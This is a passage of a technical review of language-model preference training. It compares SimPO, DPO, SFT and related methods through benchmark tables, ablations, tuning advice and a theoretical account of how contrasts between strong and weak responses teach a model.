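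| Llama 3 Instruct | 26.0% / 22.3% | 40.3% / 32.6% | 44.7% / 33.8% |

SimPO scored higher than DPO in all eight comparisons. Its largest lead, 7.5 points for Llama 3 Base on Arena-Hard, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because that benchmark did not correct for length and the SimPO model's answers there were 25% longer than the DPO model's. The smallest lead, 1.2 points for Llama 3 Instruct, is within the margin of error.

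Meng and colleagues later trained Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model with both methods. SimPO scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 67.8%, but they were nearly level on Arena-Hard, at 59.1% and 58.9%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote, the SimPO version ranked 25th and the original model 36th. Human votes are better evidence than a model judge's ratings, but this result compares SimPO with the original Gemma model, not with DPO.

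To find out which of the changes mattered, Meng and colleagues removed them from SimPO one at a time, and also added them to DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with total instead of average log-probability | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
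| DPO with average log-probability | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |

Averaging log-probabilities over the response's tokens mattered most. Without it, SimPO did worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. For Mistral Base, adding averaging to DPO brought it almost level with SimPO, so dropping the reference model contributed little there. For Mistral Instruct, averaging made DPO worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to response lengths, which differed systematically between chosen and rejected responses in the Base data but were similar in the Instruct data.

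A model can get better at telling good responses from bad while its own responses get worse, so judging training by its margins can be misleading. In the experiments, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly as γ increased, but its win rate rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

### Does SimPO beat DPO?

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a theoretical review, states that SimPO "consistently outperforms DPO" and recommends it as the default for most developers. Its only source for the claim is Meng and colleagues' paper. It also gives AlpacaEval 2 scores of 31.5% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO on Llama 3 8B, which don't match either of the Llama 3 results in that paper. The review adds an explanation of SimPO's success but no independent evidence for it.

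Some later results agree with the original ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on SFT learning rates, SimPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B. But those experiments used the same two datasets as Meng and colleagues' Base models, and other comparisons have had different results.

One possible reason is that SimPO was tuned more than DPO. Meng and colleagues searched over twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO, with four learning rates for each method. The best of many attempts tends to look better than the best of a few, even when the methods are equally good.

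Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested eight preference methods under a common procedure, with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Besides DPO and SimPO, the eight include two other well-known methods:

- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the reference model but uses a squared error, which pulls the margin towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow without limit.
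- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage by adding to the SFT loss a term that raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

A third alternative, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs no pairs, because it learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

In the main comparison, all eight methods started from an SFT model. When summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4o chose the SimPO model's summary over the reference 91.6% of the time and the DPO model's 91.2% of the time, against 35.6% for the SFT model. With 500 test posts, the difference between SimPO and DPO is only two summaries. On general instructions, SimPO did best on Arena-Hard for Mistral 7B, but IPO did best on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the methods were statistically indistinguishable. Gorbatovski and colleagues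 conclude that many reported advantages over DPO disappear when the methods are tuned equally. They also found that ORPO worked much better after a separate SFT stage than in its original one-stage form (24.1% against 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2), which is a reason for caution about skipping SFT.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how to train an open chat model, reports the least favourable result for SimPO. The experiment started with an early SFT model that averaged 55.7 across the paper's benchmarks and trained it further on UltraFeedback. SimPO lowered the score to 51.8 and 52.9 in two different settings, and ordinary DPO lowered it slightly, to 55.2. DPO with average log-probability reached 57.3 at its best, although a poor setting brought it down to 46.8. Two attempts are too few to show that SimPO could not have done better. Even so, the highest-scoring method kept the reference model and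 took only the averaging from SimPO.

Researchers later repeated the comparison on the finished Tülu 3 SFT model, using pairs in which a small Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a smaller one wrote the rejected response. DPO raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, and SimPO raised it to 62.4. The DPO loss again used average log-probability, so the two methods differed mainly in the reference model and γ. About 70% of the gap came from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1% and SimPO 28.4%, a reversal of the 2024 result. SimPO scored higher on four of the other ten benchmarks. The DPO score was the best of five runs with different random seeds, which may explain part of its one-point lead.

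These results support averaging more than they support SimPO as a whole. SimPO can outperform DPO, but which method performs better depends on the starting model, data, benchmark and tuning effort.

### Choosing β, γ and the learning rate

SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO because averages per token differ far less than totals do. Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5 for SimPO, whereas they tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO. Reusing a DPO setting for SimPO can ruin the model. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO's performance collapsed with β = 0.1 and three passes through the data, probably because such a small β puts the target out of reach. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the averages would have to be 10 apart to reach the target, so a typical token of the chosen response would have to be about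 22,000 times as probable as one of the rejected response. A sensible model would not reach that ratio, so the weight would stay above 0.5 throughout training.

No single value of γ suits every model. In Meng and colleagues' four main experimental setups, the target gap in average log-probability (γ/β) ranged from 0.12 for Mistral Instruct to 0.8 for Mistral Base. The same gap is also harder to reach for some pairs of responses than others. If two 40-token responses differ only in a short phrase, a gap of 0.5 in the averages requires a difference of 20 in total log-probability, and most of that has to come from the phrase and the words whose probabilities depend on it. *SimPER* (2025), which proposes a method without such hyperparameters, notes that SimPO and similar losses need extensive tuning.

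The learning rate can matter even more, because a rate that improves chat performance may damage other abilities. When users complained that the published Llama 3 models had become worse at other tasks, Meng and colleagues retrained the Llama 3 chat model at several learning rates. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
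|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. Anyone choosing by the chat benchmark alone would have picked the model that was worst at mathematics. Gemma 2 showed no such trade-off, so the loss is not inevitable.

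### What the reference model provides

Meng and colleagues found that dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Developers can get much of this saving with DPO too by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them, as the Tülu 3 developers did.

Unlike DPO, SimPO has no term in its loss that measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and it is not derived from the RLHF objective. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing deteriorates. They did not see this happen with careful tuning, and they credit small learning rates, varied training data and the robustness of large models. A larger γ increases the weight of every pair, so it pushes the model further from its starting point, although Raheja and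 Pochhi describe γ as a form of regularisation, meaning a restraint on training.

It is less clear how much protection DPO's reference model gives. For Llama 3 Base, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 46.3% after SFT to 38.7% with DPO and 31.5% with SimPO, which suggests some benefit. For Llama 3 Instruct, it fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO, so the reference model made no useful difference. Meng and colleagues also tried adding the SFT loss on the chosen response to the SimPO loss as a safeguard. In a version of Llama 3 Instruct trained with better preference labels, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

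A reference model may be more useful when SFT data are scarce. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on different fractions of UltraChat before applying each preference method. With 1% to 5% of the data (roughly 2,000 to 10,000 conversations), DPO and IPO did better than SimPO. With about 10%, every method came within 5% of its full-dataset score. A developer with a few thousand examples of a particular tone or teaching style would be in the range where DPO did better, although these tests measured general helpfulness.

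### SimPO and SFT on behavioural tasks

Direct comparisons of SimPO with SFT on character, tone, teaching style or implied meaning are hard to find. The experiments described above start SimPO from an SFT or chat model and measure general chat quality, summarisation, knowledge or reasoning. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests DPO and its variants with and without prior SFT, but on 13 benchmarks of dialogue, reasoning, mathematics, question answering and truthfulness. *PersonaArena* (2026) comes closer because it trains models to play characters, but it uses SFT and DPO, not SimPO.

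A good DPO result on one of these behaviours is therefore weak evidence that SimPO would also do well. Both methods learn from the same preference pairs, but response length, the starting model's existing tendencies and the training settings affect them differently. Even on general benchmarks, which method scores higher has varied between experiments.

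## Why might comparisons suit questions with no single correct answer?

Questions about tact, tone and implied meaning often have several good answers, but an SFT dataset may contain only one gold response per prompt. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the model gives that response a probability of 1. If the glasses reply is the gold response to the grandmother poem, training to zero loss would eliminate the rhyme reply as well as the flattering one. A preference pair requires less because it only ranks two responses. This is why Wu and colleagues recommend DPO over SFT for social questions.

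### What a loss of zero requires

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) state this difference as a theorem in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. As either the SFT loss or the DPO loss approaches zero, the probability of the rejected response approaches 0. The probability of the chosen response approaches 1 under SFT, but need not do so under DPO.

They prove the claim about DPO with an example. A prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains a single pair, which marks response 1 as better than response 2.

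| Model | Response 1 (chosen) | Response 2 (rejected) | Response 3 (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A model with a DPO loss of zero | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| The model with an SFT loss of zero | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The probability of response 1 has fallen to two thirds of its reference value and that of response 2 has fallen to zero, so the margin is infinite and the DPO loss is zero.

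If response 3 is the rhyme reply, this is a good outcome, because the flattery has gone and the model can still give either honest answer. But response 3 could also be "What a beautiful tribute, don't change a word", which no annotator has seen. The DPO loss would still be zero, even though the model would flatter 80% of the time, up from 70%.

DPO permits several good answers but doesn't require them, because its loss is also zero when the chosen reply has a probability of 100% and the rejected reply and a third reply have 0%. In the simplified model where each reply has its own score, DPO moves only the chosen and rejected scores. If the chosen, rejected and third replies start at 30%, 20% and 50%, raising the chosen score by 1 and lowering the rejected score by 1 gives 59%, 5% and 36%. Moving each of those scores by 3 instead gives 92%, 0.2% and 8%. With endless training, the chosen reply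 would approach 100%, as it does with SFT.

In real models, the probabilities move differently. Yin and colleagues trained small code models on 2,500 pairs and tracked the probabilities of several types of response. SFT raised the probability of the chosen response. DPO lowered it, along with the probabilities of the alternatives they tracked, which in one task included programs more efficient than the chosen one. They conclude that the lost probability moved to the output that was already most probable. That output may be better or worse than the chosen response, and the DPO loss does not distinguish between the two cases.

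### A test on code

Yin and colleagues predicted that SFT would be enough for tasks with a verifiable best answer, and that DPO after SFT would help on tasks without one. They trained each of six models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on six coding tasks, separately using SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. They could therefore test whether DPO can replace SFT and whether it adds anything afterwards.

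SFT alone matched or beat both alternatives for every model on correctness, which automatic tests can verify. For the three tasks without a verifiable best answer, the table counts the models for which SFT followed by DPO beat SFT alone, using two measures. The first is the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts worked and improved on the benchmark's own solution. The second is how many of the working programs improved on that solution.

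| Desired quality | Worked and improved on the benchmark | Improved on the benchmark, among working programs |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 4 of 6 models | 5 of 6 models |
| Low complexity | 1 of 6 models | 3 of 6 models |
| Conciseness | 4 of 6 models | 6 of 6 models |

Adding DPO after SFT usually gave working programs more of the desired quality, but Yin and colleagues suggest it may also have reduced the number of programs that worked. When DPO replaced SFT, it did worse on the combined measure in all 18 comparisons. The prediction therefore holds only partly, and only when DPO follows SFT.

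Code efficiency is also an imperfect proxy for tact. Even if nobody knows the fastest possible program, a computer can determine which of two programs is faster by counting the instructions each executes. There is no similar measure for comparing the tact of the two honest replies to the poem.

### Judging answers that one could not write

People can often rank answers they could not have written. Language models can generate those answers cheaply, so human judgement is the main expense. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating a large pool of responses to each prompt and asking people to compare only the most informative pairs. In the paper's DPO experiments on film reviews and dialogue, this method made better use of a fixed number of labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

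The pool still has to contain a good response, because if every candidate flatters the poet, the winner is only the least flattering. Ease of judging is a reason to collect comparisons, but it doesn't by itself justify training with DPO, since a developer can also use the winners as gold responses for SFT.

### SFT with several good answers

The argument against SFT assumes a single gold response. Suppose instead that the dataset contains the glasses reply and the rhyme reply equally often. The average loss is then

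−½ log π(glasses) − ½ log π(rhyme)

which is lowest when each reply has a probability of 50%. In general, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each response the same probability as its share of the data. SFT can therefore learn a spread of answers if the data contain one.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The training loss weighted each answer by the share of people who gave it. Jo measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's, which reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to make them match. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions absent from training.

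Free-form answers were harder. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something that people read besides books, and measured total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Training reduced this distance by only 0.07, to 0.67, on unseen questions. Replies to a poem vary far more than these short answers, so matching their full range would probably be harder still.

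SFT may not need several gold responses to the same prompt. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained three models, each with a single pass through data from more than 90 tasks, many of which have a wide range of valid answers. A model cannot predict which valid answer will come next, so it achieves the lowest average loss by spreading probability over all of them. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the trained models had a lower loss than the original pretrained models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other.

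By the same reasoning, a model could learn a range of honest responses from a thousand poems with replies from different good editors, if training stops before it memorises the examples. But Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) report in *SED-SFT* that ordinary SFT often concentrates a model on a few response patterns.

### What a forced choice leaves out

DPO also has a problem when two answers are equally good. An annotator choosing between the glasses reply and the rhyme reply has to reject a good response, and DPO then lowers that response's probability relative to the other's.

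Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or unacceptable instead of picking a favourite. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three responses. At least two responses had majority approval for 85 prompts (79%), so keeping only the winner would have discarded an acceptable answer. Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963.

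The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority approval. The figure shows that many responses were good enough, but not that the participants held coherent rival views. A forced choice would still have hidden how many responses they found acceptable.

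Asking several people about each pair gives a fuller picture, but DPO does not reproduce the split in their opinions. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer the glasses reply to the rhyme reply, and that the reference model gives the two equal probabilities. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(margin) = 0.6, which gives

π(glasses) / π(rhyme) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

The table shows how the two replies would divide their combined probability at the optimum.

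| Training | Glasses reply | Rhyme reply |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a 60:40 mix of the two replies | 60% | 40% |
| DPO with β = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| DPO with β = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| DPO with β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

If a modest majority of comparisons favour one reply, DPO with β = 0.1, a common setting, almost eliminates the other. RLHF shares DPO's objective and would do the same with the same β.

### One scale for everyone

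DPO assumes, as the Bradley-Terry model does, that a single scale of quality explains everyone's choices. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this assumption can fail for a mixed population even if each person's choices fit the model. They also show that, with unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often a response wins against the alternatives in the dataset.

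Their example has three equally large groups of readers, who give these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. If the three start with equal probabilities and β = 0.1, DPO gives the medium summary a probability of 36%. Maximising the average reward with the same penalty would give it less than 2%. Similarly, a model trained on labels from people who want comfort and people who want line-by-line criticism might learn to give vague, mildly positive feedback that neither group much likes.

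A compromise can be reasonable. Shirali and colleagues treat the average reward as the natural goal, but they accept that how to weigh different people's interests is a social question as well as a technical one. Their other objection to the Borda count, that its ranking depends on which alternatives the developer includes, is harder to dismiss. In 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, they found that changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

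Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot show which response has the highest average reward, so collecting more of them would not help. Knowing which labels came from the same person allows an approximate correction. An exact correction is possible if every group labels every pair, but with more than three groups, any DPO-style loss that achieves it must discard the pairs on which the groups disagree.

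They tried such a loss on Llama 3 8B with three simulated groups, which preferred short, medium and long texts respectively. The model's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. A separate reward model reached 89.6% even with anonymous labels, so much of DPO's error in this test came from something other than the labels' anonymity.

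The 2026 review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also discusses these limits and reports a related analysis by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue for richer feedback than a choice between two responses. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for each choice. One annotator may prefer the glasses reply for its honesty and another for its detail, but a label that records only the choice is the same for both.

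### Training on conflicting opinions

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO on questions that divide people. They started from surveys of how many people in a country give each answer to questions about global issues. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote responses expressing the different answers. In the preference pairs, the chosen responses expressed opinions in the same proportions as the survey, and the rejected responses expressed opinions picked at random. The trained model had to state an opinion and then write a response supporting it.

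The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between Pythia 2.8B's opinions and the survey's, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Country | SFT | SFT then DPO | SFT then GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO nearly tripled the distance, and also raised it in all three countries for GPT-2 Large, the other model tested. During training, the margin grew for pairs in which the chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling for pairs in which the chosen response expressed the least common one. The 60:40 calculation helps to explain this, because SFT had already taught the model the split and DPO then pushed it further towards the majority.

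GDPO, Yao and colleagues' own method, trains the model directly on the proportions of opinions and uses DPO only to teach which response fits a given opinion. In the American data, its responses matched the stated opinion 58% of the time, compared with 47% after either SFT or DPO. Comparisons were therefore useful for teaching the model how to express a view once another part of the loss had set how often to express it.

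The models are small and old, and the data suited SFT. The larger American dataset had about 177,000 training examples based on only 469 survey questions, which gave SFT a range of opinions to imitate. With one gold response per question, SFT would have had much less to learn from.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied disagreement between real annotators. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each response, and the raters disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on toxicity ratings combined in five ways. GPT-4o mini scored the outputs. The study compared the trained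 models with the same models before DPO, not with models trained by SFT.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But requiring unanimous ratings may have worked poorly simply because that rule would discard about 85% of the responses. Averaging leaves only one rating per response, yet it did almost as well as keeping them all, so the benefit seems to come from using everyone's judgement rather than from preserving the disagreement. Lower toxicity also does not show that the models represented minority views any better.

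Some disagreement between annotators is error. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability during training and gives unreliable annotators less weight. On a dataset with 227 annotators, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Llama 3 8B chat model from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%. But someone who sincerely prefers blunt criticism of poems may disagree with the majority as often as someone who chooses carelessly. AlpacaEval relies on a single model judge, so we can't tell from a higher score which of these annotators lost influence.

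## Is it the contrast between two responses that teaches?

When DPO does better than SFT, the cause could be the chosen responses, their contrast with the rejected ones, or both. One way to find out is to train with both methods on the same chosen responses, which should be no better than what the model already writes. SFT on these responses should leave the model unchanged or make it worse. If DPO still improves the model, and reversing the pairs removes the improvement, the contrast must be responsible.

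Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran several tests of this kind in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. They hypothesise that some preference pairs, though not necessarily all, can train a model to give better responses than the chosen ones, even when SFT on the chosen responses would not help.

All the models in these tests had already been through SFT. The experiments therefore compare DPO with a further round of SFT and do not show whether DPO could replace the first round.

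### Counting bold headings

The simplest test used the number of bold headings in a response, which a program can count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for bolded sections. Geng and colleagues had the same model answer prompts with an exact number of headings, checked the count automatically, and collected 16,384 training examples. They treated more headings as better.

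| Training | Headings in gold or chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average number of headings to 4.4. DPO with three headings in the chosen responses raised it to 81.1, because the rejected responses had only two. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed it. The model learned the direction of the difference within each pair, regardless of how many headings the chosen response had.

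The figure of 81.1 shows a strong training signal, but it also overshoots grossly. In one example, the number of headings rose from 5 to 89, and the model bolded almost every word of a garbled answer about graph theory. The preferred response in every pair had more headings, and no pair showed that there could be too many. Geng and colleagues may have made this worse by picking the training settings that did best on a validation set, where they counted more headings as better. SFT can overshoot too, as the result for nine headings shows, but by much less.

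The same thing could happen with tact. Suppose that in every pair of replies to a poem, the chosen reply makes one criticism and the rejected reply makes none. DPO might then teach the model to criticise every line. Adding pairs in which the rejected reply is too harsh would give the model evidence of where to stop.

### Learning from weaker models

Geng and colleagues next tested general ability. They removed every response in UltraFeedback that came from a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1,100. The best remaining model was rated 1,091, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the strongest model they trained on these data, was rated 1,176. They used the remaining pairs for DPO and the chosen responses alone for SFT.

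A second test, on 50,000 prompts, used the model's own responses as chosen and those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B as rejected. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on weaker models' chosen responses | 56.1 |
| DPO on pairs of weaker models' responses | 64.5 |
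| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own responses over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the smaller model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

With the weaker models' responses, SFT lowered the score by 7.8 points and DPO raised it by 0.6. The smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, falling from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rising to 59.0 with DPO. These pairs did rely partly on a stronger model, because GPT-4's scores determined which response was better.

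The test with the model's own responses removes that help. It used no judge, and by construction the chosen responses were exactly as good as the model's own. DPO gained only 0.4 points, which is weak evidence by itself, but training on the reversed pairs lowered the score, as the hypothesis predicts.

The larger experiment described earlier with SimPO provides stronger evidence. DPO on pairs of responses from two small Qwen models raised the Tülu 3 SFT model's average score to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, gave 63.0. The cheaper Qwen pairs needed no judge because the larger model's response was always the chosen one. GPT-4o agreed with that choice in 80.5% of pairs, and using its labels for the Qwen pairs instead gave 62.9.

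A model trained on preference pairs can also outperform both of the models that wrote the responses. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's responses to those of a 1-billion-parameter version, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 76.0% to 81.5%. The better of the two Llama models scored 75.7%.

### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each question is a list of random numbers, x, and the right answer is "yes" if a weighted sum of those numbers is positive. The correct weights form a vector θ*, and a model applies the same rule with its own vector of weights, θ. Its error rate is the angle between θ and θ* divided by 180°, so a model is right 80% of the time if θ is 36° from θ*, 70% at 54° and 60% at 72°.

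Suppose that a student with 80% accuracy learns from two teachers with 70% and 60%. The better teacher's answer to each question is the chosen response and the worse teacher's answer is the rejected one. The proof uses a simple preference loss without DPO's weight or reference model:

L = −[log p(chosen answer) − log p(rejected answer)]

When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. Averaged over all questions, the training step points in the direction θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the two teachers' weight vectors, scaled to length one. The part of this step that points towards θ* is

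cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279

This number is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, even if both are poor. SFT on the chosen teacher's answers would instead make the student more like that teacher, eventually lowering the student's accuracy to 70%.

The rest of the step comes from the teachers' mistakes and lies at right angles to θ*. It does harm if it reinforces the student's own mistakes. Write a₀, a_c and a_r for the cosines of the angles between θ* and the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Training starts by improving the student if

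(a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the step reinforces the student's mistakes. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student.

The improvement may be tiny, however. If all three models' mistakes are exactly perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. Training indefinitely would then lower it to 57%, below either teacher, so it matters when training stops.

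If the worse teacher makes the same kind of mistakes as the better one, but more of them, most of the error cancels and the step points to within 27° of θ*. A student that also makes mistakes of that kind would pass through θ* during training. This calculation supports pairing models from the same family, which are likely to share weaknesses, although language models are far more complicated than logistic regression.

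### What the contrast contains

Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference in quality needs to be by building 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They always labelled the larger model's response as preferred, and GPT-4o rated a sample of the responses on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained models' scores rose with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55, then levelled off.

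Two datasets made the Tülu 3 SFT model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a very capable 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall is especially harmful when even the rejected response is much better than what the model being trained would write.

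The larger model in a pair can be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted 57.6% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version resisted 71.1%. After DPO on pairs that favoured the larger model's responses, the Tülu model's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues suspect that resistance fell because the contrast favoured the less safe model. That can explain only part of the effect, because resistance also fell, to 82.0%, with Llama pairs in which the favoured model was the more resistant one.

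### The same test in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used this approach to train its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For DPO, the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. A development version averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered scores on all ten benchmarks and brought the average down to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9.

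The result agrees with that of Geng and colleagues, though it is not fully independent, since Geng and several co-authors also worked on Olmo 3. The test also differed from theirs because the chosen responses were not weak by the usual measure. They came from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 and beat the SFT model on every benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that these responses were still worse than the examples already used for SFT. Alternatively, the extra SFT may have disrupted reasoning habits that the model had already learned. The experiment shows that DPO can improve a model with responses that no longer help as SFT examples, but it does not show why they stopped helping.

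DPO brought its largest gains in mathematics and coding, but the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The next stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers, working code and compliance with instructions, and used a model to judge open-ended chat. Ettinger and colleagues tested whether this stage made DPO unnecessary by running it with and without DPO beforehand.

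| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 |

Reinforcement learning repaired the loss in instruction following and kept most of DPO's advantage, which was 2.6 points before this stage and 2.2 points after it. These figures come from one run of each kind, so small differences between them mean little.

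Experiments on a second Olmo 3 model, which answers without writing out its reasoning, tested the effect of the rejected responses. Ettinger and colleagues first tried to improve their older preference data by using stronger models to write the responses and a stronger judge to rank them. The average score was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data. They suspected that the responses had all become too good to differ much. Adding responses from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and then using the worst response to each prompt as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. The last change did not alter the chosen responses, so its gain of 1.1 points came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

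Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, reused the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs for DPO after SFT. Their mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called "experts". At first DPO made the model less accurate. The mechanism that spreads work evenly between the experts was still running, and it changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism switched off, the top-ranked expert changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO raised the average score from 71.6 to 72.7. They did not report testing SFT on the chosen responses, so the result shows that the pairs can improve a model after SFT, but not that the contrast caused the improvement.

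### The case for the chosen response

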